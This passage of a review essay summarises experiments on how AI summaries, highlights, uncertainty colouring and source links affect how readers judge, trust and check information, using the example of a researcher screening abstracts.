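Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each step, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and each person saw all four combinations across the four products. The reviews were real, and the researchers made the summaries from Amazon's own AI text, reversing its judgements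 by hand where necessary, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up".

Order clearly affected how far the summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction. The table shows these shifts, calculated from the paper's regression model for someone with an average earlier rating.

| Position of the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 points | 1.48 points | 0.89 points |
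| After the reviews | 0.16 points | 0.62 points | 0.39 points |

A summary that came first had more than twice the effect of one that came second. The likelihood of buying followed a similar pattern, with an average shift of 0.82 when the summary came first and 0.38 when it came second. Customer reviews, by contrast, had about the same influence in either position. In the main planned analysis, which pools summaries and reviews, putting the summary first increased the average shift by 0.25 points for attitude and 0.22 for the likelihood of buying.

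Negative summaries moved people much further than positive ones, but part of that gap may come from the scale. People had just read a seller's description, and someone who already rates a product four out of five can go up only one point but down three. The statistical model adjusts for the earlier rating, but in the same way for positive and negative summaries.

When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. Conflict increased the reviews' effect on attitude by 0.67 points and the summary's by only 0.08. Wang and colleagues describe the first source as an anchor, a starting point that people fail to move away from. Their results suggest a weaker effect, because reviews that came second were as influential as those that came first. The figures also measure the shift after each source rather than the gap between the two groups' final ratings, so they don't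 show how much of the summary's early influence remained at the end.

In triage, the lasting damage from a misleading summary depends on whether the reader goes on to the source. A reader who goes on to the abstract will probably correct much of her first impression, but one who rejects the paper based on the summary has no chance to do so. Amazon and Google both put the summary first.

Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They usually ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, and in about 28% of cases they did so even though the summary had moved their rating further. The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5% of cases. People who say they ignore AI summaries may therefore be wrong, and a warning to trust AI less might do little for them because they already believe they don't trust it.

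The experiment probably overstates the influence of ordinary summaries. Real summaries tend to be more measured than those in the experiment, where every judgement pointed the same way. Shoppers can also read more than four reviews, and they may be more careful when spending their own money on themselves.

### Learning from a summary or from links

Even a summary with no errors, important gaps or changes in tone could leave a reader knowing less, because it combines the sources for her. This is the theory behind *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

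In the first study, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some learned about the subject with Google and others with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote the advice. The two tools may have provided different facts as well as presenting them differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of presentation.

The second experiment removed that problem. All 1,979 participants typed a single query, but they received the same prepared information whatever they typed. One group saw it as a set of linked websites, and the other as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. The third experiment used the topic of living more healthily to compare ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above the search results. This kept the platform the same, though not the exact facts. In the fourth, other people rated the advice that participants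 in the third had written.

The results were consistent across the series. People who learned from summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and put less thought and time into their advice. Their texts were shorter and more similar to one another, and readers were less likely to adopt the advice. The difference remained when the summaries included live web links, and also when the topics mattered to participants personally.

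The experiment with identical information is the most persuasive, because missing facts cannot explain its result. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more deeply when they discover and combine sources themselves. But the summary groups also spent less time on the material, and more time with the same summary might have closed some of the gap. The outcomes are also indirect measures of learning. Someone who wrote short, unoriginal advice may have learned enough but not felt like writing more, and participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

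Studies that tested learning more directly found smaller differences or none. *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) had 194 people learn about debated topics with either a traditional search engine or an AI chat, and found no significant difference in how much they learned or how critically they reflected. Its exploratory results suggest that people's intellectual humility and the strength of their existing views may matter more than the tool. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), students wrote richer and more precise requests to a language model than to a search engine, but their graded results were no different. Both studies tested conversations, where people can ask for more, so a fixed summary might do worse.

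The evidence is therefore stronger for reduced effort and thinner writing than for a loss of factual knowledge. The first two effects matter less while the researcher is sorting abstracts than when she later writes her review, because the review, like the advice in Melumad and Yun's experiments, depends on combining sources.

### Clicks outside the laboratory

People in experiments know someone is watching, so records of ordinary browsing are a useful check. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study by Chapekis and Lieb, which found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in the results.

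That comparison cannot show how many clicks the summaries prevented, because Google decides which searches receive one. If it shows summaries mainly for questions that a paragraph can answer, people might have clicked less on those pages anyway. An eye-tracking experiment by Rolon-Merette and colleagues, which Schott and colleagues describe, compared Google pages with and without an AI Overview. The overviews attracted attention and people found them useful, but the click rate did not change. Given this result and the small drop in Schott and colleagues' own experiment, the size of the effect is uncertain.

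Fewer clicks on one page also don't necessarily mean that people visit a narrower range of websites. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that when people took up language models, they visited a wider range of websites and increasingly combined the models with ordinary search. Their attention also shifted away from a few dominant sites. The data cover language models in general, not just summaries on search pages, and the paper describes an association. Starting a new project, for example, might lead a person both to use AI and to visit unfamiliar websites.

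Neither kind of record shows whether a visit was necessary, because the data show a search without a click either way. Someone who reads a museum's opening hours in the summary and closes the page has lost nothing if the hours are right, but someone who reads that a treatment works may have missed the sentence in the source that limits the claim to one group of patients.

### When skipping the source is efficient

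Research on older search engines shows that people can judge the relevance of documents better while opening fewer of them. Schott and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which Tombros and Sanderson gave people short extracts chosen to match their query, instead of the first few sentences of each document. People found more of the relevant documents, selected fewer irrelevant ones and needed to open fewer full texts. Unlike AI summaries, however, these extracts kept the documents' own wording, as highlights do.

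AI tools save time in a similar way but are less predictable. Schott and colleagues report that people finished search tasks faster with AI in 2025 experiments by Kaiser and colleagues and by Spatharioti and colleagues. Kaiser and colleagues also found that users visited far fewer primary sources, although greater speed could help them complete more tasks successfully. In Spatharioti and colleagues' work, people's accuracy fell on questions that the model tended to get wrong. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* found that people doing research with ChatGPT reported less mental load than people using a search engine, but the search engine users seemed to engage with the material in more depth.

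Whether the researcher should open a source depends on how likely it is to change her decision and how much a mistake would cost. In the earlier example, reading an abstract takes 1.5 minutes, keeping a useless paper wastes 20 minutes, and missing a relevant paper is as bad as keeping five useless ones, which makes 100 minutes. If the summary makes her want to reject a paper, reading the abstract is worthwhile when the chance that it will reveal a mistake is above

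1.5 / 100 = 1.5%

If the summary makes her want to keep the paper, the threshold is

1.5 / 20 = 7.5%

Rejections therefore need more checking, as with the screening tool's verdicts, but in an hour she can read at most 40 of the 100 abstracts. She should skip those where a mistake is very unlikely, such as a paper on software for dentists that matched her search because it contains the word "reminder". The gist is enough for these, and reading further would leave less time for papers that need it. The gist is also enough to judge whether a search is going in the right direction. One participant in the academic search study used the summary to check whether the keywords were right, and a small error in describing one paper hardly matters for that purpose.

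Skipping the source is more likely to harm a reader's decision when it depends on a detail the summary may have left out, such as the length of the trial or the number of dropouts. If that detail appears only in the body of the paper, the abstract won't be enough either. Skipping the source is also riskier when the reader needs to know how strong the evidence is, because a change in emphasis can make a tentative result sound firm.

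She can also combine the two. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a hybrid approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem or find search terms, then use a search engine to confirm facts and check sources. The researcher could use a summary to improve her query and set aside the obvious mismatches, then spend the rest of the hour on abstracts where a missing detail could change her mind.

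## AI highlights that direct attention or mark doubt

Highlights could help a researcher find a detail without replacing the author's words. In an abstract, a highlight usually marks a sentence worth reading. In AI-written text, it may mark a sentence to check because software has calculated that it could be wrong. The unhighlighted text is supposedly less important in the first case and safe in the second, so a reader may skip it and miss a fact, or trust it and accept an error. Some screening tools also highlight the evidence behind a verdict, which can encourage readers both to skip the rest and to trust it.

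### How Scim chooses and spaces its highlights

*Human-AI Mechanisms for Scholarly Knowledge Synthesis* (Fok, 2025) describes Scim, a reader for scientific papers that colours whole sentences according to whether they state the paper's objective, what is new about it, its method or its results.

A small language model called MiniLM uses each sentence and its neighbours to predict which kind of sentence it is, if any. The developers first trained it on labelled abstracts, but it did poorly on the body of a paper, so they added 606,400 sentences from 3,051 papers on language technology and labelled them with simple rules. One rule checked for words such as "we" and "this paper", and another treated "novel" or "propose" as a sign of novelty.

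People who tried an early version of Scim felt uneasy when a long passage had no highlights, so Scim favours sentences in paragraphs that don't have one yet and aims for about one per paragraph. A highlighted sentence may therefore be only the best one in a minor paragraph. Readers can ask for more or fewer highlights in the whole paper or in a single paragraph.

To test the model, the developers had three freelancers mark the significant sentences in each of 20 papers. The developers measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's choices that people also marked and the share of people's choices that the model found. The model scored 0.533, while the freelancers scored 0.725 against one another. Even experienced readers disagree about what matters, so no single set of highlights will suit all of them.

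In a laboratory study, 19 people answered multiple-choice questions about papers, using either Scim or an ordinary PDF viewer.

| Where the answer was | Average time with Scim | Average time with PDF viewer |
|---|---|---|
| In a highlighted passage | 93.8 seconds | 127.3 seconds |
| Outside the highlights | 94.8 seconds | 108.0 seconds |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. First-attempt accuracy was about the same, at 80% with Scim and 76% without.

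Highlights in the wrong place did not slow people down, which is reassuring, but the task made recovery easy. Participants knew that the paper contained an answer and had to keep looking until they got it right. A researcher sorting papers doesn't know whether a paper contains the fact she wants, so if she is looking for dropouts and none are highlighted, she may move on to the next paper.

Twelve people then used Scim for two weeks and kept diaries. In 74 of 105 entries, they reported that the highlights had helped, especially with dense passages and unfamiliar topics. Several complained that a highlighted sentence made little sense without the text around it, so they had to jump back and forth. One reader who had little interest in a paper treated the highlights as a summary and did not look closely at the rest.

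A larger trial ran from August to October 2023 on Semantic Reader, a public website for reading papers. Half the site's users got the highlights, and 19% of the 20,200 people who opened a highlighted paper actively used the feature. The trial found no significant effect on how many papers people viewed or how far they scrolled. Neither measure shows whether people skipped more of the uncoloured text.

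### Fading words without hiding them

GP-TSM does the reverse of highlighting: it turns the less essential words grey. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, built it with GPT-4, and it works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a paragraph with instructions to delete words that add little to its meaning, without adding or changing any. It produces eight shortened versions.
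2. Software restores any words that GPT-4 changed. It then scores each version on its grammar, its length, its closeness in meaning to the original and how little GPT-4 had reworded it.
3. The best version goes back to GPT-4 for further shortening. The process stops when none of the eight new versions deletes anything.

Words that GPT-4 cut in the first round appear in the lightest grey, words cut in later rounds are darker, and words it never cut stay black. Even the lightest words are meant to be legible. A reader can skip all the words lighter than a given shade and still have grammatical sentences.

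In the main study, 18 people read three passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and answered four questions on each. One passage was in plain text, one used GP-TSM, and one used an older method that greys out common words. People averaged 8 minutes 7 seconds with GP-TSM and about 9 minutes 15 seconds with plain text, and they scored significantly higher with GP-TSM (p = 0.021). An earlier study with 18 other people, in which a person had corrected GPT-4's cuts, found a similar saving of 1.4 minutes. Both groups were small and made up of strong readers recruited at a university, and the passages were far shorter than a paper.

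Gu and colleagues call a design "AI-resilient" if readers can notice a choice the AI has made, judge whether it suits them, and recover if it doesn't. For example, a summary of "Reminders helped patients, mostly those under 50, for three months" might leave out "mostly those under 50", while GP-TSM might only grey it out. A researcher interested in older patients could still see the phrase, judge from the surrounding words whether it matters to them, and read it without opening anything. One participant recovered this way, and complained that the software had greyed out words that linked one idea to the next.

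A bad selection can lower readers' performance even when all the text stays visible. Like GP-TSM, the older method hid nothing, and it greyed out about as many words. Participants could tell that its choices were poor, rating them 2.38 out of 7 for making sense, compared with 5.91 for GP-TSM. They still scored significantly lower with it than with plain text (p = 0.045). *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), an older experiment on sorting documents, also found that bad highlights could lower workers' accuracy, while good ones did not raise it significantly. A list of key sentences did not measurably help the writers in Song and colleagues' chat experiment either.

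### A highlighter that finds nine decisive sentences in ten

A reader can recover from poor highlighting only if she looks at the text that was not highlighted. Suppose a researcher is screening 100 abstracts, 20 of which belong on her list, and each of those 20 contains a single sentence that shows it belongs. The software highlights 90% of these sentences. If she reads only the highlighted text and rejects every paper in which she finds no such sentence, she will wrongly reject the two papers whose key sentences were not highlighted.

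On average she will lose two of the 20 papers. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that she loses at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The highlighter is right on nine papers out of ten, but she will probably lose at least one paper in almost every batch. She loses more when a decision depends on more than one fact. If she needs both the type of reminder and the number of patients, and they are in separate sentences, the highlighter finds both in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of papers, and she loses about four per batch.

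Misses may also cluster in one type of paper. Fok reports that Scim's models seemed to do worse on papers outside computer science. If a highlighter fails mainly on one type of trial, the researcher might still miss only two papers on average, but those could be the only two trials of that type. Checking a few ordinary abstracts would not reveal the problem.

She can recover some of the lost papers by using the rest of her hour to finish abstracts. Suppose she takes 15 seconds to read the coloured sentences in each abstract, or 25 minutes for all 100, and another 75 seconds to read the rest of an abstract. In the remaining 35 minutes, she could finish 28 of the 82 abstracts that had no decisive highlight. If she picked them at random, she would recover about a third of the lost papers, and she would do better if she used the titles to choose. Spacing the highlights evenly could make the choice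 harder, because every abstract has some colour and none looks as if the software has missed anything.

For triage, a highlighter should therefore mark too much rather than too little, because an unnecessary highlight wastes only a few seconds, while a missing one can lead a reader to overlook a relevant paper. But if a highlighter found 90% of the important sentences with the same F1 score as Scim's model, only about 38% of the sentences it highlighted would be important, and readers might start ignoring the highlights.

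### Colouring numbers that may be wrong

Doubt highlights, by contrast, are meant to make readers suspicious of AI text at the right moments. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from spring 2023 that show why readers need this help and how much of it colour can provide.

In the first experiment, 90 crowd workers compared pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some workers used an ordinary search engine, while others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and gave no links. On four easy comparisons, the two groups were about equally accurate (92% with search and 95% with GPT-3.5), but the GPT-3.5 group took 1.6 minutes per task instead of 3.4.

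The researchers chose the fifth comparison because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, often giving the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up when the task required them down. Accuracy fell to 47% with GPT-3.5 but was still 93% with ordinary search. Of the 51 people using GPT-3.5, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car without asking again. Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

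The second experiment added colour and involved another 120 people. Its tool used the older GPT-3 because the researchers needed the probability the model gave each piece of text as it wrote, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-3.5. The software coloured a measurement green if its probability was above 50% and red otherwise. For a figure such as 47.2, it used only the probability of "47". One group saw both colours, one saw only red, and one saw plain text.

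| Experiment | What participants used | Correct on the hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary search | 93% |
| First | GPT-3.5, plain text | 47% |
| Second | GPT-3, plain text | 26% |
| Second | GPT-3, red highlights only | 53% |
| Second | GPT-3, red and green highlights | 58% |

Both kinds of highlighting at least doubled accuracy, mainly because people asked follow-up questions. Among those who began the hard task by requesting a full comparison, 15 of 31 people with highlights asked a useful follow-up question. Only 5 of 24 did so on an easy task, where the answer was right. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either task. The highlights thus directed most of the extra checking to the answer that needed it, although about half the people who saw them still didn't check.

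Spatharioti and colleagues tested the highlights under nearly ideal conditions. They gave GPT-3 the true measurements for every query except the first one in the hard task, so errors were likely to appear in red, and anyone who asked a second time would get the correct figures. The experiment shows that people respond to a good warning, but not that a model's probabilities will provide one.

### Errors that the colours miss

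A word's probability measures how predictable it was to the model, which is only loosely related to whether the statement is true. A model that could equally well have written "about" or "roughly" gives a low probability to a harmless word. It can also give a high probability to a false number, which the software in the car experiment would have coloured green. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting low-probability code.

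Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested such highlights without ensuring that they were accurate. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four correct and four incorrect. One group saw plain answers. Another saw each word shaded red according to how improbable it was, and could hide the fainter shades. A third group saw a doubt score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw one for each step of its argument. Participants could also search the web or open links.

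Word-by-word shading made people agree with the AI more often, and none of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw scores for each step did less checking on the web and through the links, and they seem to have used the scores instead.

Several differences could explain why colour helped car buyers but not people answering medical questions. The car tool coloured only the measurements that decided the answer, whereas the medical display also shaded ordinary words. Car buyers could get the right figure by asking again, but people answering medical questions had to find and understand a source. Villavicencio and colleagues also left the methods' doubt scores unchanged, even when wrong answers scored low, because current methods are often overconfident. Their experiment is the better guide to what happens when a designer adds probabilities to an existing product.

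Readers may also assume that text without highlights is fine, as a participant pointed out in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which tested highlights on flawed arguments. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some statements make the others seem more accurate than they are. *SpanUQ* (2026) applies the same concern to highlights that mark doubt. Some methods estimate doubt by having a model answer repeatedly and comparing the results. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its answers match and the mistake gets no highlight.

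The size of this problem depends on how much the reader would have checked without the highlights. Suppose an AI tool answers one question about each of 100 papers and gets ten wrong. Its highlighter marks seven of the wrong answers and 14 of the right ones. A researcher who checks only those 21 answers misses three errors. If she had checked 21 answers at random, she would have missed about eight, so the highlights help her a great deal. A more careful colleague who normally checks 80 of the 100 answers would miss about two errors. If the highlights lead him to check only the marked answers, he saves a lot of time but misses three.

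Some highlights make wrong answers more convincing even though they aren't meant to signal confidence. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models such as Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o to repeat a question with tags around its key facts, then answer it step by step, using the same tags wherever they used those facts. Software turned matching tags into highlights of the same colour, so readers could trace each fact from the question to the answer.

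With the colours, people checked answers about 25% faster, in 47 seconds instead of 62, and were better at recognising correct ones. But when an answer was wrong, they were more likely to think it was right. This suggests that the colours made people more willing to accept answers in general, more than they helped people tell right from wrong. Suppose a question says that a trial had 400 patients and a quarter dropped out, and the AI answers that 320 finished. The "400" and the "quarter" can have matching colours in the question and the answer even though the correct result is 300.

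The tags also improved the models' accuracy, which complicates the choice for designers. If, hypothetically, tags cut a model's errors from 20 to 15 per 100 answers but raised the share of errors that readers accept from 60% to 80%, readers would accept 12 errors with or without the tags.

### Comparing quotations with their source

A highlighter can work without the model's probabilities. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares the AI's quotations with the documents they are supposed to come from. The tool runs on the open model GPT-OSS-120B and helps scriptwriters find material in 162 documents on climate storytelling. It underlines close matches in green, partial matches in yellow, and quotations that share only scattered keywords with their source in red.

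These warnings were nearly always justified. The researchers checked all 84 quotations with yellow or red underlines and found that 79 were wrong: 37 were fabricated, 36 came from somewhere other than the stated source, and six were paraphrases. They did not report a similar check of the other 1,256 quotations, so the number of green-underlined quotations that were wrong is unknown. Green also means only that the words are in the document, which may be out of date, as one participant complained.

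Twenty-six creative professionals each edited scripts for 20 minutes with the underlines and 20 minutes without. Both versions had numbered badges that opened the sources. With the underlines, people hovered over citations 21.35 times on average, compared with 3.46 times without, and their trust in the tool rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.036). Participants liked the traffic-light colours, and one said they were easy to take in at a glance.

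The sixfold increase in hovering overstates the change in checking. Almost 95% of the hovering was on the underlines, which the other version didn't have, and hovering over the badges fell to about 1.2 times per person. People opened slightly more sources with the underlines (2.58 compared with 1.77), but the difference was not significant. The best evidence that the colours guided attention is that people hovered over each doubtful quotation 3.24 times on average, compared with 0.86 times for each green one. Xu and colleagues do not report how many false quotations ended up in the scripts, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. The version with underlines also let people click on a quotation to jump to its place in the source, which could have raised trust by itself.

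Coloured highlights show readers where to look but not what to do next. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and Zhuang (2026) gave 18 people a tool that ranks the doubtful points in an answer, explains each one and offers ways to respond. Participants checked answers more efficiently and reported less workload than with ordinary confidence cues. For a researcher with 100 abstracts, the ranking may be the most useful part, because she won't have time to check every highlight.

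### When readers highlight for the AI

Software can also use readers' own highlights to decide what the AI works with later. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects reading. Forty-six people each read two opposing newspaper articles, highlighted whatever they wanted, and then wrote an essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The suggestions drew only on the highlighted passages for one group and on the full articles for the other. All participants knew in advance which text their suggestions would draw on.

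| Average per person | AI used the full articles | AI used only the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights made | 7.2 | 23.0 |
| Share of the text highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Reading time | 6.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Share of the essay that was unrevised AI text | 71% | 92% |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 4.80 | 3.72 |

All these differences were statistically significant. People whose highlights went to the AI spent longer reading, but Qin and colleagues consider the extra engagement superficial and describe it as "feeding the AI". Readers normally highlight a sentence to separate it from less important ones, which is hardly possible when almost half the text is coloured. People who highlighted more also edited their essays more in the group whose highlights had no effect on the AI, but felt less ownership of the result in the group whose highlights went to the AI.

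The study did not test what participants understood or remembered, so the claim that they read superficially is an interpretation. They may have spent some of the three extra minutes marking the text. They also had good reason to highlight heavily, because the AI could use only what they marked.

The researcher would face the same incentive if a tool built its table of trials only from sentences she had highlighted. She would have good reason to mark anything that might be useful, and her highlights would then do little to help her later find the sentence that had made her keep a paper. Qin and colleagues suggest giving readers two kinds of mark, one for their own reading and one for passages they want the AI to use.

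## Source links and whether readers check them

A highlight can only direct a reader to text already on the screen, so she needs another way to compare an AI's statement with its source document. Most tools provide a source link from the statement to the passage said to support it. The link can make checking faster, but it can also make a statement look reliable before the reader has checked it.

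### How software produces a link

Software can search for the source before or after the model writes its answer. Searching first is called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the researcher asks whether text-message reminders keep working after three months. The software compares her question with passages from the 100 papers and picks the closest few. It then prompts the model to answer from those passages and to cite, by number, the passage each sentence is based on, and it turns those numbers into links.

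In the other method, the model answers first and the software then searches for documents that resemble the answer. For a trust experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) sent each GPT-4 answer to Google and attached the top one or five results. GPT-4 wrote without access to those results, so the links might support an answer but were not its sources.

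Both methods can produce a link that is real and relevant but doesn't support the sentence. Suppose the answer is that reminders still helped after six months, but in the linked trial they helped for three months and had no effect by the sixth. A model that received the passage about this trial could have misread it or merged it with another trial. A search run after the answer was written could have picked the trial because a passage denying a claim uses nearly the same words as one asserting it.

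A link may also lead to a sentence that only repeats another paper's finding, so readers have to open that paper too to see the evidence. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 collect excerpts for and against two claims, and a doctoral student judged all 113 of them. The student agreed with the model's label on 73.5% of the supporting excerpts, and considered nearly all the others relevant to the claim but lacking specific evidence. Only 36.4% of the excerpts labelled as a paper's own supporting evidence contained original data or results. Another 40% contained theory, synthesis or interpretation.

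### Trust in links that nobody opens

Readers cannot see these problems without opening the link, so a bad link might raise trust as much as a good one. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested this on 4,927 Americans, who rated Google's January 2024 AI answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. People trusted the same text more, and were more willing to share it, when it had reference links. Their ratings did not change significantly when one of the links was invalid.

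Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are wrong, but they replaced only one reference in each of seven answers. They left the other two answers unchanged because Google's own references there were already hallucinated. The experiment shows that people overlook a bad link among others, not that they accept an answer whose links are all bad. Links also raised trust significantly for only three of the nine questions.

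In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no links, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw links, the software took the links from other participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite an unrelated page.

Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Adding links raised trust significantly, but five links did not raise it significantly more than one. According to the abstract, trust rose even when the links were random. In the paper's regression, however, valid links added 0.39 points and random links only about 0.13, an increase that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Readers therefore seem to have noticed something wrong with many of the random links, even though most readers never checked them.

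In this experiment, checking a link meant moving the mouse over it to see its web address. People did this for 9.8% of the answers that had links. When people checked random links, the answers got an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as answers with no links. People who checked also trusted the answers less in general, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. After checking a random link, people did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

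### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether people accept wrong answers, which trust ratings don't capture. In their experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four and wrong on four. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

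GPT-4o generated the answers and explanations in the summer of 2024. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, mostly accurate pages. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask more when Theta was right | Wanted to ask more when Theta was wrong |
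|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

People shown only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the difficult questions made the wrong answers more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The six-point increase was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was (p = 0.002).

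Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. But if people behaved as they did here, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would decide correctly about 77% of the time with both sources and an explanation, and 71% with sources alone. The extra AI errors they accepted with an explanation would still matter if those errors had serious consequences, as they do when the researcher wrongly rejects a paper.

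Explanations also made people much less willing to ask a follow-up question, by about the same amount whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources also reduced willingness, but less so when Theta was wrong. Participants wrote down what they would ask but received no reply, so the experiment cannot show whether asking would have corrected them.

Some explanations contained contradictions. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had such contradictions, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent (p = 0.002). The contradictions occurred in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, and Kim and colleagues did not add or remove them, so differences between the questions may account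 for some of the gap.

Sources can help only if people use them or take their presence as a cue. When links were available, participants opened at least one 25.8% of the time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that more careful readers were more likely to open links. Even after opening a mostly accurate source, 63% gave the same wrong answer as Theta.

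### Who checks

Other studies also found little checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses data from people's ordinary Google searches. The table also includes the visitors who tried Qlarify during a conference.

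| Setting | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google pages with an AI summary | Clicking a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits |
| GPT-4 answers to people's own questions | Moving the mouse over a link | 9.8% of answers |
| ChatGPT, the most-checked of nine chatbots | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Qlarify at the conference | Viewing the evidence | 14.8% of answers |
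| Theta's difficult factual questions | Opening a link | 25.8% of answers |

These figures measure different actions, so they can't be ranked against each other. The students were explicitly told to evaluate accuracy, but they rarely opened references, and they rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above four out of five. They hovered over references more often than they clicked them, which suggests that readers use previews more than links to full pages.

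Averages also hide large differences between people. Of the 308 people who used Theta, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar split in how often people checked six AI answers against sources they chose themselves. In that study, 82 people did so for all six answers and 63 never did. Most opened none of the links the AI supplied. Counting clicks on an AI's links may therefore miss readers who check its answers elsewhere.

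### Matching each claim to its evidence

If readers overlook bad links because links give so little information, more precise evidence might make them more careful. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that breaks both the answer and its sources into individual claims.

Before anyone asks a question, PaperTrail uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the claims in each paper and simpler software to find sentences in the paper that may support them. When a user asks something, the model writes an answer without citations. PaperTrail then splits the answer into claims and matches them to the claims in the papers. The interface shows matched claims on teal cards and relevant claims that the answer left out on red ones. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. PaperTrail can therefore reveal omissions, which ordinary links cannot do because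 they have to be attached to a sentence in the answer.

One study compared two interfaces, one of which linked sentences in the AI's text to passages in the source papers. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited two AI drafts of about 300 words, one with each interface. One draft combined the findings of four papers on Mars missions, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism.

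| Average per person | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the differences in trust (p = 0.015) and usability (p = 0.026) were statistically significant. The paper calls the difference in clicks marginally significant, but its p-value of 0.137 is weak evidence. Participants became more sceptical of the model but kept just as much of its text.

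Time is a likely reason. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer each question they typed. More than half of them complained about the time limit. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the three panels too cluttered for a laptop. PaperTrail made the evidence more detailed, but it probably didn't make checking any easier.

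The study measured reliance by comparing the words of the draft and the final text, so it may have missed small but important edits. Nobody graded the final texts for accuracy. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that with ordinary links, people who trusted the model more kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), while with PaperTrail, trust and the amount of text kept were almost unrelated (0.06). They suggest that the interface affected people in different ways, but with 26 participants that is speculative.

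### Unfolding evidence inside the answer

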